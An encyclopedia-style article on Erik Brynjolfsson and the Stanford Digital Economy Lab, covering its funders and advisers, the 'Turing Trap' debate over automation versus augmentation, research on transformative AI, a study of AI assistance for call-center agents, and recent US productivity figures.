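# Erik Brynjolfsson and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab

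## The lab, its leaders and its funders

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is a research group at Stanford University that studies how digital technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes work, productivity and economic growth. It is part of the interdisciplinary Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has directed the lab since it started in July 2020. Most of its research concerns whether AI will replace people at work or make them more productive.

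Automation means using AI to do a task in place of a person. Augmentation means using AI to help people do more, or do new things. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and is the usual measure of the gains from either. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to raise productivity growth to several times its historical rate. This definition is stricter than the wording on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Erik Brynjolfsson* page, "systems poised to rapidly reshape productivity, labor markets, and prosperity."

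Productivity figures alone cannot answer the lab's question. Suppose ten clerks, each working eight hours, answer 400 letters a day, or five letters per hour worked. If software takes over half the letters and the firm keeps only five clerks, the office answers the same 400 letters with 40 hours of work, and labor productivity doubles to ten letters per hour. If the firm instead keeps all ten clerks and the software drafts replies for them to correct, they might answer 800 letters in their 80 hours. Labor productivity is again ten, but no clerk has lost a job. Augmentation does not guarantee jobs, however, because five clerks with good software could answer all the letters if only 400 came in. Researchers need records of who is working to see what has happened to the clerks, which is one reason the lab studies payrolls as well as output.

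On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's home page, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues openly state their aim that people become "more empowered, not displaced" as machines grow more capable. They also state their belief that augmentation "will unlock the greatest gains for everyone." Unlike the aim, which is a value judgment, this belief is a claim about how economies work, and evidence could count against it, including evidence that the lab's own researchers collect.

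### Brynjolfsson's path to Stanford

Brynjolfsson earned two degrees in applied mathematics and decision sciences at Harvard in 1984, then a doctorate in managerial economics at MIT. The Stanford Graduate School of Business profile *Erik Brynjolfsson* lists him on the faculty of MIT's Sloan School of Management from 1990 and in a named chair there from 2001 to 2020.

In his early work, Brynjolfsson was among the first researchers to measure how much information technology adds to productivity, and how much of that gain depends on organizational capital and other intangibles. These are nonphysical assets that a firm builds up over time, such as staff training, working procedures and a sensible division of tasks. Computers and these assets make each other more valuable, so a company that buys computers without reorganizing will usually get less from them than one that does both. Brynjolfsson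 has applied this idea to AI, arguing that managers today will have to reinvent their organizations as an earlier generation had to redesign its factories.

At MIT, Brynjolfsson also studied online commerce. His work included models for pricing information goods and the first estimate of the value of the wider product choice in internet shops (the "long tail" of items that few people buy). He directed the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research center, and co-founded its Inclusive Innovation Challenge, which recognizes people and organizations that use technology to benefit everyone. He also wrote books for a general audience with Andrew McAfee, an MIT research scientist. The best known, *The Second Machine Age*, argued that computers are doing for mental work what the steam engine did for muscle.

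Stanford announced Brynjolfsson's move on February 24, 2020. In Stanford HAI's announcement, *Erik Brynjolfsson to Join Stanford Faculty* (2020), he called the chance to lead the new lab "a huge part of what attracted me to Stanford" and said he wanted to steer technological change toward shared prosperity. He also said he had been flying to Silicon Valley more and more often to meet the people building the technology, and that living there would make in-depth research easier. The lab opened that July. According to The Stanford Daily's *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020), Brynjolfsson, the principal investigator, led it with Christie Ko, former associate director of the MIT initiative.

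Brynjolfsson still directs the lab. Stanford HAI's *Erik Brynjolfsson* page lists him as its associate director and a senior fellow, and as the Jerry Yang and Akiko Yamazaki Professor. He is a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), which co-sponsors the lab, and a professor by courtesy in the economics department and the business school. He is a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the nonprofit through which many American economists circulate their papers.

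### Staff and research areas

Ko is the lab's executive director and handles planning, strategy and program development. She previously managed corporate fundraising and oversaw the research portfolio at MIT, according to Stanford HAI's *Christie Ko* page. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, who also holds a chair at MIT, is faculty lead for digital society at both HAI and the lab, and works on using AI to improve social institutions. Susan Young leads strategic initiatives, shaping the lab's priorities and collaborations. One of her projects is *The Digitalist Papers*, a series of essay volumes. The second volume, which the lab released in December 2025, contains 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI.

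Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen do much of the labor research. Chandar, a labor economist who worked at Uber for two years before earning a doctorate at Stanford, is now a research scholar and research director for AI economics and policy, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Bharat Chandar* page. Among other questions, he is studying which workers would find it hardest to adjust if AI changed hiring, and so where help should go. Chen, a research scientist with a doctorate from Cornell, uses large payroll datasets to study how generative AI affects employment, wages and the demand for skills.

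Connacher Murphy, a research manager, turns the scholars' work into figures that the lab can update quickly. These go into the AI Economic Indicators, a set of public dashboards that the lab launched in June 2026 and plans to place under a new Stanford AI Economics Observatory. Philip Trammell, a postdoctoral economist whose work is more theoretical, studies what would happen to growth if machines could do essentially all work, and how the first signs of such a change would appear in national data.

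HAI counts economics as one part of a wider program, and the lab is its main center for research on the economic effects of technology. The lab divides its own work into four areas:

- Economics of Transformative AI, which covers the possible effects of very capable AI on growth, jobs and the distribution of income.
- New Measures of the Economy, which develops statistics for an economy that uses a great deal of AI.
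- Digital Platforms and Society, which looks at how online systems and AI-equipped organizations might encourage people to behave well toward one another.
- AI Agents, which deals with software that acts on a person's behalf, and with how to make it serve that person's interests.

These headings overlap, and the lab files its best-known paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, under both of the first two. The paper uses payroll data to study young workers in jobs where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks. Some of the lab's activity is also far from labor economics. In November 2026 the lab and the publisher Holtzbrinck held a meeting on authorship in the age of AI. The day before, about 40 researchers, students and builders gathered at Stanford to try out collaborative science in which everybody brings an AI agent.

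### Who pays for the work

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes its supporters' names but not the amounts they give. Its *Support* page lists 17 foundations and other grant-makers, 21 companies and six individual donors or couples. The grant-makers include the National Science Foundation, which is a federal agency, and long-standing funders of social science such as the Russell Sage Foundation.

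The companies on the list include Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, all of which develop AI. The list also includes Accenture, Infosys, KPMG, McKinsey and PwC, which advise other firms on technology or install it for them, as well as banks, insurers, PepsiCo and the luxury group LVMH. A company can get onto the list through HAI's own membership program, the lab's Corporate Affiliate Program, sponsored research, a donation or a contribution in kind, so readers cannot tell from the list whether Google paid for any particular piece of research.

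The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes terms for only one funding route, its *Corporate Affiliate Program*, which charges members $50,000 a year. The five members are the payroll company ADP, Autodesk, Capgemini, Denso International America and Nasdaq, which together pay $250,000 a year at the listed price. Members are invited to events, have access to the lab's researchers and can send a visiting scholar. A member may give extra money and ask that it go to a certain research area or a named professor, but the program's director decides how to use it, and the lab must share the results with all members and the public. Sponsored research projects require a separate contract and separate money.

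Several of the philanthropic donors are concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and appears on the list under both names. Two of these donors have published figures. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* notice records a recommended gift of $120,000 to Stanford for a workshop, which the lab helped organize, on the economic and social effects of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy classed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI.

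The larger sum, $400,000, came in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It appears on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* list under the heading "Economics of Transformative AI," in support of Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford. The committee chooses recipients without taking applications. Its other gifts that year went to organizations such as the Center for AI Safety, so it evidently regards the economics of very capable AI as part of the same problem as AI safety.

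This group of donors also funds the study of the present-day economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* page lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Siegel Family Endowment among the funders of the dashboards. The lab thus draws support both from companies that sell AI and from donors who worry about where it is heading, and any finding about jobs or growth would be unlikely to suit all of them.

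### ADP, the advisers and Workhelix

ADP, which processes payrolls for employers, pays the lab a membership fee and also lets its researchers use anonymized payroll records. The payroll study of young workers and the monthly dashboard that grew out of it both depend on those records. When the dashboard launched, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) described it as a collaboration with ADP Research, the company's research arm. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, belongs to the lab's advisory group and to the team behind the dashboards. In July 2026 she joined Brynjolfsson, Murphy, Chandar and Chen in presenting the latest figures to the public. If ADP stopped sharing its records, the researchers would need another source to keep following these workers month by month.

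The lab's advisory group includes senior people from AI companies. Its co-chairs are Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, and James Manyika, who oversees research at Google. Other members include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI who now runs the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The group also includes academic economists, among them the Nobel laureates Bengt Holmström and Michael Spence and Diane Coyle, a productivity specialist at Cambridge.

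According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Advisory Group* page, members advise on research priorities and contribute to "setting the long-term research agenda." The page does not list reviewing results among their duties. Google is also a corporate supporter; OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of supporters. Some advisers are also donors. Jeff Wilke, a former head of Amazon's consumer business, gives as an individual. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, co-founded two of the philanthropies on the list. Jerry Yang, the co-founder of Yahoo!, gives to the lab and chairs Stanford's board of trustees. Brynjolfsson's professorship is named after Yang and Akiko Yamazaki.

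Brynjolfsson has a business interest in how companies use AI. He is co-chairman of Workhelix, which he co-founded in 2022 with McAfee, Wharton professor Daniel Rock and a fourth partner. Workhelix breaks a client's jobs down into tasks and scores each task for how well AI could handle it. The client can then plan where to adopt AI and later check whether it is working. The approach grew out of academic research, and Brynjolfsson had been presenting it in papers and boardroom talks. He concluded that software would bring it to more companies, according to TechCrunch's *Workhelix taps years of research to help enterprises*. Workhelix's customers include Accenture, Wayfair and Coursera.

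Workhelix and the lab share some backers. Enterprise AI World's *Workhelix Secures $15M to Assist Organizations Turn AI Hype into Business Value* lists Accenture's venture arm among the investors in a $15 million funding round, along with Murati, Wilke and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, all three of whom belong to the lab's advisory group. Accenture is also a Workhelix customer and a supporter of the lab.

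These connections are all public, but no single statement lists them all. Brynjolfsson's World Economic Forum biography names Workhelix and describes its business. In his NBER disclosure statement, he instead reports that industry, government and nonprofit organizations partly fund the lab, and that he has given more than 400 talks, some of them for pay.

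## The Turing trap and the risks of transformative AI

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, is Brynjolfsson's best-known argument for augmentation. He argues that AI researchers have spent decades trying to match human abilities, and that if they succeed, most people could lose their economic power and then their political power. The name refers to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed an "imitation game" in which a machine succeeds if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson expects human-like AI to bring great wealth and more leisure, but he worries that too much effort goes into it compared with machines that help people do new things.

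He starts from the premise that workers can insist on a share of what a business earns if the business cannot earn it without them. A doctor has this bargaining power when a scanner detects what no doctor can see but a doctor must still act on the result. But if a machine does the doctor's existing work, the hospital can refuse the doctor's demands and use the machine.

Brynjolfsson takes the underlying theory from the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot cover every eventuality. Under these agreements, whoever controls an asset essential to the business can hold out for better terms. For most of history, much of what businesses could not do without was knowledge in people's heads. Employers could not own it, and no one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized firm, so power stayed spread out. Once a firm has put that knowledge into software,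 it can own, copy and sell it.

Brynjolfsson concedes that everyone could still receive a generous income in a fully automated economy. But people whose work nobody needs would have little bargaining power if the owners of the machines later decided to pay them less. The owners could also use their wealth to gain political influence and block any change in the rules. He calls this a trap because the people who most need new rules would have lost the means of getting them. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners "reneged" as they gained power.

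The claim that economic weakness leads to political weakness is the least certain part of the argument. Retired people produce little for the market, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and have kept their pensions. But their example is weak evidence about the society Brynjolfsson worries about, in which most adults depend on others as retirees do and a small group owns nearly everything productive.

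### Ancient Greece and the pull toward automation

To show that augmentation can also create more value, Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical craftsman Daedalus built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks. The machines herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics, repair carts and treat the sick by bloodletting. Labor productivity rises sharply and the Greeks are free to do as they like, but they have no goods or medical treatments that they didn't have before. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not exist at the time. These also created new work, and Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now have occupations that did not exist in 1940.

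In the thought experiment, Daedalus's machines do only the jobs that Greeks already had, and none of them does research. Machines that could also invent might have produced antibiotics and aircraft without human help. The example is therefore good evidence that new products matter more than cheaper old ones, but much weaker evidence that people will always be needed to create them.

Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, executives and investors have incentives to favour automation, even if augmentation is worth more. Existing human skills are convenient targets for technologists because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. A professor can assign one to a graduate student as a well-defined project. Executives can automate a single task without redesigning the business, and can easily measure the saving. Many investors also like companies that can grow without hiring. As a contrast,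 he cites Amazon, which could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookshops but instead changed how customers find and buy books.

Firms also do not bear all the harm from automation. When a company lays people off, their families and towns bear part of the loss, which in Brynjolfsson's account includes more crime and addiction. By contrast, a company that trains its workers may lose the benefit to a competitor that hires them away.

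Policymakers add to the imbalance through taxes. Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both would owe $210 million in corporate tax at the US federal rate of 21%. The first firm and its staff would also owe payroll and income taxes. If each employee costs the firm $100,000 and taxes take 30% of that, the government collects another $30 million, for a total of $240 million. Brynjolfsson says the firm without employees pays "far less." At these wages it pays an eighth less, and a larger wage bill would widen the gap.

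Taxes on wages push a firm toward automation when it decides whether to hire. The difference in revenue does not itself have this effect, because both owners end up with the same profit. In this example, an employee who costs the firm $100,000 takes home $70,000. A machine that does the job for $90,000 is cheaper for the firm, even though the employee would have done the same work for $70,000 without these taxes. Brynjolfsson notes that in 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

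His main remedy is therefore to tax labor and capital more equally, or even to favor wages, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low pay. He also wants governments to provide or subsidize training, and estimates that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other human capital for every dollar of machine-learning technology. He wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for what AI can help people do that they could not do unaided. He does not want to slow the technology down. In a footnote he admits that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice, and says this is one reason to prefer broad taxes and training to rules about particular technologies.

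### Whose tasks does AI automate?

That footnote anticipates the main criticism of the essay. Three University of Toronto economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one worker's task can augment another worker. The effect on inequality then depends much more on whose tasks AI takes over than on whether engineers intended to imitate people.

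In their model, making a product requires two tasks, one of which only some workers can do well. Suppose a unit sells for $100 and takes an hour of each task. One worker has the special skill and two do not. Each has two hours to work and could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. Without AI, the firm hires only the skilled worker, who makes one unit and earns between $60 and $100, depending on how the worker and the firm bargain. The other two workers earn $60 each in other jobs.

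Suppose an AI system does the skilled task for $40 a unit. All three workers can then spend both hours on the ordinary task, enough for two units each. Suppose also that splitting the job between person and machine wastes 30% of the output. Each worker then produces 1.4 units, worth $140, of which $84 is left after paying $56 for the AI. The two ordinary workers can gain up to $24 each, but the skilled worker loses if the old job paid more than $84. In general, the AI raises the sector's surplus when 2α(1 − β)(1 − c) is greater than 1, where α is the total number of workers per skilled worker, β is the share of output lost by splitting the job, and c is the AI's cost as a fraction of the product's price. In this example, the expression equals 2.52.

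If the economy had only the skilled worker, the same AI would give a figure of 0.84, and a worker who had been earning the full $100 would be worse off. Agrawal and colleagues identify this case with the Turing trap. The gains in the first case also depend on what the AI costs. If its owner charged about $57 a unit instead of $40, each worker would be left with roughly $60, the amount ordinary workers earned before. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have enough market power to charge that much. If they do, the result is close to what Brynjolfsson feared, even though more people have work in the sector.

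London taxi drivers are one of their examples. Most used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets, but phone maps then made the same knowledge available for free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but navigation software combined with ride-hailing apps let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone. That is a large increase in opportunity, though these figures don't account for hours or earnings.

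The economists also cite computers and the internet, which mostly did things that people could not do and so count as augmentation by Brynjolfsson's standard. Yet these technologies raised the pay of highly educated workers and reduced middle-wage work in bookkeeping, clerical jobs and manufacturing. This is a serious problem for any rule that favors augmenting technology as such. Among Brynjolfsson's remedies, it applies most to his proposal for new AI benchmarks, since his tax and training proposals do not require anyone to classify technologies.

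Brynjolfsson still draws this contrast. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of a public statement he helped organize, he calls for guiding AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them." Ajay Agrawal, one of his three critics, also helped organize the statement.

Both sides of this argument assume that people keep some useful work. In the Toronto model, the ordinary workers gain because the AI cannot do the second task. Brynjolfsson's essay relied on his own research, published in 2018, before ChatGPT and the AI agents that followed it. That research looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

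The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled what happens when machines can do nearly everything. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize his results in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, writing that human wages could settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, and that labor's share of income would approach zero even if people still had some role. Wages need not fall as that share shrinks. If workers earn $60 out of every $100 of output, and output grows sixtyfold while their pay stays the same, they are no poorer, but they receive only 1% of the total and have far less bargaining power.

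Under those conditions, the essay's economic case for augmentation mostly fails, because people would have little left to add. But its political warning becomes stronger, because almost everyone would depend on income that somebody else controls. Better benchmarks would do little to change that. The remaining questions are who owns the machines, what governments can tax, and whether people without economic leverage can keep their political rights.

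### A research agenda for transformative AI

Brynjolfsson has taken up these questions with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Agrawal. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), they ask economists to prepare for AI far more capable than today's. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold for transformative AI is growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical rate. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labor and capital do not account for. If the historical rate is 1% a year, growth three to five times as fast would cut the time it takes to double from about 70 years to roughly 14 to 23 years.

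This definition concerns results, so researchers could in principle use national statistics to check whether AI meets it. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, used a looser definition borrowed from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky: AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. Neither definition specifies what the AI must be able to do. This matters because very capable AI might still not raise growth that much if slow physical experiments or regulatory approvals hold it back.

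The 2025 agenda has nine "Grand Challenges," which cover growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, economic relations between countries, the spread of information, safety, well-being and the course of the transition. The 2024 draft's questions on income distribution cover wages and jobs, whether inequality of income and wealth will grow, and how AI will interact with social safety nets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose tracking labor's share of national income and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

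Their questions about power, which are close to those of the Turing trap, are whether a few companies or countries will end up with most of the economic power that AI creates, and how that would change politics. On safety, they want economists to help weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, possibly including threats to humanity's existence, and to work out how AI could follow society's preferences. The agenda treats existential risk as a subject for economics, alongside wages and growth. In November 2026 it appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, where AI researchers are more likely to see it.

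### Could AI centralize economic decisions?

The NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2026 volume edited by the same three economists, contains sixteen studies that came out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. The editors told contributors to assume that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and to work out what follows in their own fields. (The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, one of the lab's advisers.)

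*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson's own chapter with the Harvard economist Zoë Hitzig, begins with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this obstacle in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can own, and it lets the head office process far more information than any group of managers could.

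They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Local ownership motivates managers to put in effort because they could still earn something on their own if relations with headquarters broke down. Central ownership makes it easier to coordinate the cafés. Once managers' knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's value the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, the condition is met when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. Central ownership can also produce more with a smaller gain, depending on how much headquarters contributes.

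The second effect appears when there are more cafés. Suppose there are 100 and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 50, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 2.4 before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, the required multiple falls to about 1.2.

Real businesses have moved in this direction for decades. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four-firm concentration ratio in US retail, which measures the four largest firms' share of sales, rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends fit their theory, but they began long before powerful AI and have other possible causes, so they are weak evidence about what AI will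 do.

Avi Goldfarb, another of the Toronto critics, thinks AI could just as well decentralize power. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's head office often has the valuable know-how, such as in marketing and supply chains, while the local outlet follows a manual. An AI that gave outlets this know-how could let them do without the head office. He also expects AI to spread quickly, citing a finding that 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could decentralize power if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but think the advantages of coordination will usually outweigh this effect. Much depends on whether many companies sell powerful AI or only a few.

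The chapter also changes the argument of the Turing trap. In 2022 Brynjolfsson believed that protecting workers' power could also make society richer, because augmentation creates more value. In his model with Hitzig, central control can be more productive. Keeping power dispersed might then reduce output, and competition would not keep it dispersed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see several ways for this economic power to become political. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and the AI companies that run search and summarize the news can influence what the public reads. In the longer run, people who expect little return from education may get less of it, which could weaken civic life. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention possible countermeasures, including citizens' assemblies, rights over personal data and public wealth funds, but endorse none.

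### Paying for safety and for people without wages

In another chapter of the NBER volume, Chad Jones calculates how much it would be worth spending to make AI less likely to destroy humanity. He starts from the value that people place on small reductions in their own risk of death, which economists infer from everyday choices. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, his answer is probably more than 1% of GDP a year, with baseline estimates around 16%. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, those percentages equal $300 billion and $4.8 trillion. The gap between them shows how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions, but the editors still describe the work as a rigorous justification for substantial spending on safety.

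The second volume of *The Digitalist Papers* focuses more on policy. The first dealt with AI and American democracy; Brynjolfsson edited the second with Agrawal, Korinek, Alex Pentland and the economist Daniel Susskind (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). According to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in their essay for the second volume that governments must preserve their ability to raise money so they can support displaced workers and keep essential services going. In their chapter in the NBER volume, they propose first shifting taxes from wages to consumption and later taxing autonomous AI systems directly.

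This goes further than Brynjolfsson's tax remedy in *The Turing Trap*, which was meant to stop the tax system from discouraging employment. Korinek and Lockwood are planning for a time when there may not be enough wages left to tax, and when most firms look like the one with a billion dollars in profit and no staff.

Betsey Stevenson, a former chief economist of the US Labor Department, writes in the same volume that if AI makes much human work unnecessary, people will need other sources of purpose and societies will need other ways to maintain trust. Her contribution widens the lab's usual question, since even a generous income may not replace everything a job provides.

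### Brynjolfsson's position in 2026

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and the AI researcher Tom Cunningham released "We Must Act Now," a three-paragraph statement. It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The possible results include large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the total approached 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Axios attributed the broad agreement partly to the statement's "tight and vague" wording.

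John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing." He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine and blamed those who steered nuclear power for ruining it. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed, wrote that good AI has to complement people and that this "requires a redirection," because in his view the current pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to push people out of meaningful work.

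Cochrane's objection applies most strongly to officials who would favor augmenting technologies over automating ones, since the Toronto economists find it hard even to tell the two apart. It applies less to Brynjolfsson's original tax proposal. Governments already influence the choice between people and machines by taxing them differently, and taxing them more equally would reduce that influence.

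A month later Brynjolfsson sounded calmer about the present. He told the Washington Post, "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," though he expected entry-level jobs to suffer, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). This fits the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's report that its payroll research had, by August 2026, found no widespread displacement but a 19% employment gap for young workers. The July statement is about what AI may do over the next decade, so a healthy job market in 2026 does not contradict it.

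## Productivity in one company and in national statistics

The lab's clearest evidence that AI can help workers comes from a customer-support operation based mostly in the Philippines. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled agents improved by more than 30%, while the most skilled improved by almost nothing.

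A typical chat with a small-business owner lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it finding out what was wrong. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, followed the conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions and could edit or ignore them.

The company could not give everyone the tool at once because two employees of the AI supplier ran all the training and a limited budget capped the number of users. Managers also tried not to send a whole team to training together. In October 2020, 5% of the active workers on an average team had the tool, and by January 2021, 70% did. In between, agents with the tool worked alongside colleagues who did the same job without it.

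This let the economists compare changes over time. Suppose an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the assistant and 2.4 afterwards, while a colleague still waiting for it goes from 2.0 to 2.1. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 0.3 problems an hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison for thousands of agents with the equation

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

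Here y is the number of problems agent i solves per hour in month t. The term δ covers anything that affects all agents that month, such as tax season. The agent's usual performance is α, and X is time in the job. AI equals 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect. The last term, ε, is the variation the other terms don't explain.

The estimated gain falls from 24% to 15% after controlling for each agent's usual performance and experience, partly because the agents who received the assistant were already better than those who never did. Managers chose who went to training, so some bias could remain. The economists therefore also estimated the gain using the date each agent's team first got access, and found a larger one. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, but the economists had no record of its control group, so they compared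 the pilot's users with all other agents.

### Who gained, and why

Problems solved per hour rose by 36% among the fifth of agents with the weakest earlier performance. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The top fifth showed no significant change in productivity, but they resolved a somewhat smaller share of problems and their customers were a little less satisfied.

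This is probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Its supplier had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. The advice was new to novices, but experts already knew most of it. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones.

Some of this was real learning. During software outages, agents who had used the software for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy.

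This is augmentation by Brynjolfsson's definition, since a person stays in charge of every conversation. But it also resembles the first step of the Turing trap, because the company put its best agents' knowledge into software. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, but the economists had no data on individual pay or on the company's demand for labor, so they could not tell whether the best agents lost bargaining power or whether the company later hired more novices or fewer. They also worried that top agents were following the AI's suggestions more and more, which could leave future versions with less original expertise to learn from.

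A later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba supports the main result. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), researchers randomly gave some support agents an AI assistant, so managers' choices about who used it could not bias the results. Those agents identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings, whereas average customer satisfaction had barely changed in the earlier study.

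GPT-3 is a very old model by 2026 standards. Its successors could give agents better advice, but they could also handle many chats without an agent, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to what a support department would gain today. It is an even poorer guide to gains across a whole economy. If the workers in one occupation put in 2% of a country's hours and all became 15% more productive, the result would be a one-time rise in national productivity of about 0.3%. A large national effect would require similar gains in many occupations, and companies would have to reorganize to use the time they saved.

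### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson uses the productivity J-curve, which he developed with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, to explain why such gains take years to reach national statistics. Companies that adopt a major new technology must first spend heavily on training, new procedures and redesigned jobs. National accounts record the cost of this work but miss most of what it creates.

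A hypothetical company's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 each. One year, ten of them stop serving customers to redesign the business around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, and measured productivity drops to $90,000 per employee. But if the new procedures are worth $1 million, the company has still produced $10 million in total, and its productivity has not fallen. The next year, all 100 employees serve customers again and sales reach $12 million. Measured productivity rises 33%, from $90,000 to $120,000, but the true increase is 20%, from $100,000 to $120,000.

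The official figures are therefore too low during the investment and too high in the recovery. This makes the theory hard to test with productivity figures alone, because a supporter can attribute any fall to investment and any later rise to the returns on it. For example, ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, too late for companies' reorganization around it to have caused that year's 1.5% fall in US productivity. Yet that fall and the 3.0% rise in 2024 together look like a J.

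### Did a "harvest phase" begin in 2025?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the gains had begun to appear. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He concluded that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase," Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Brynjolfsson added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

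Brynjolfsson relied on two figures: the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and forecasters' running estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 3.7% a year. When output grows much faster than the number of workers, output per worker rises.

The payroll figure held up, but the output figure did not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) included the new job counts in March and showed fewer hours worked and higher productivity for much of 2024 and 2025. The bureau first put fourth-quarter growth in nonfarm business output, which covers about three-quarters of GDP, at 2.6%, then lowered it to 1.5%, according to the revised release in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

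| US nonfarm business, 2025 | First release | Revised release |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, annual average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Productivity, fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Output, fourth quarter, annualized | 2.6% | 1.5% |

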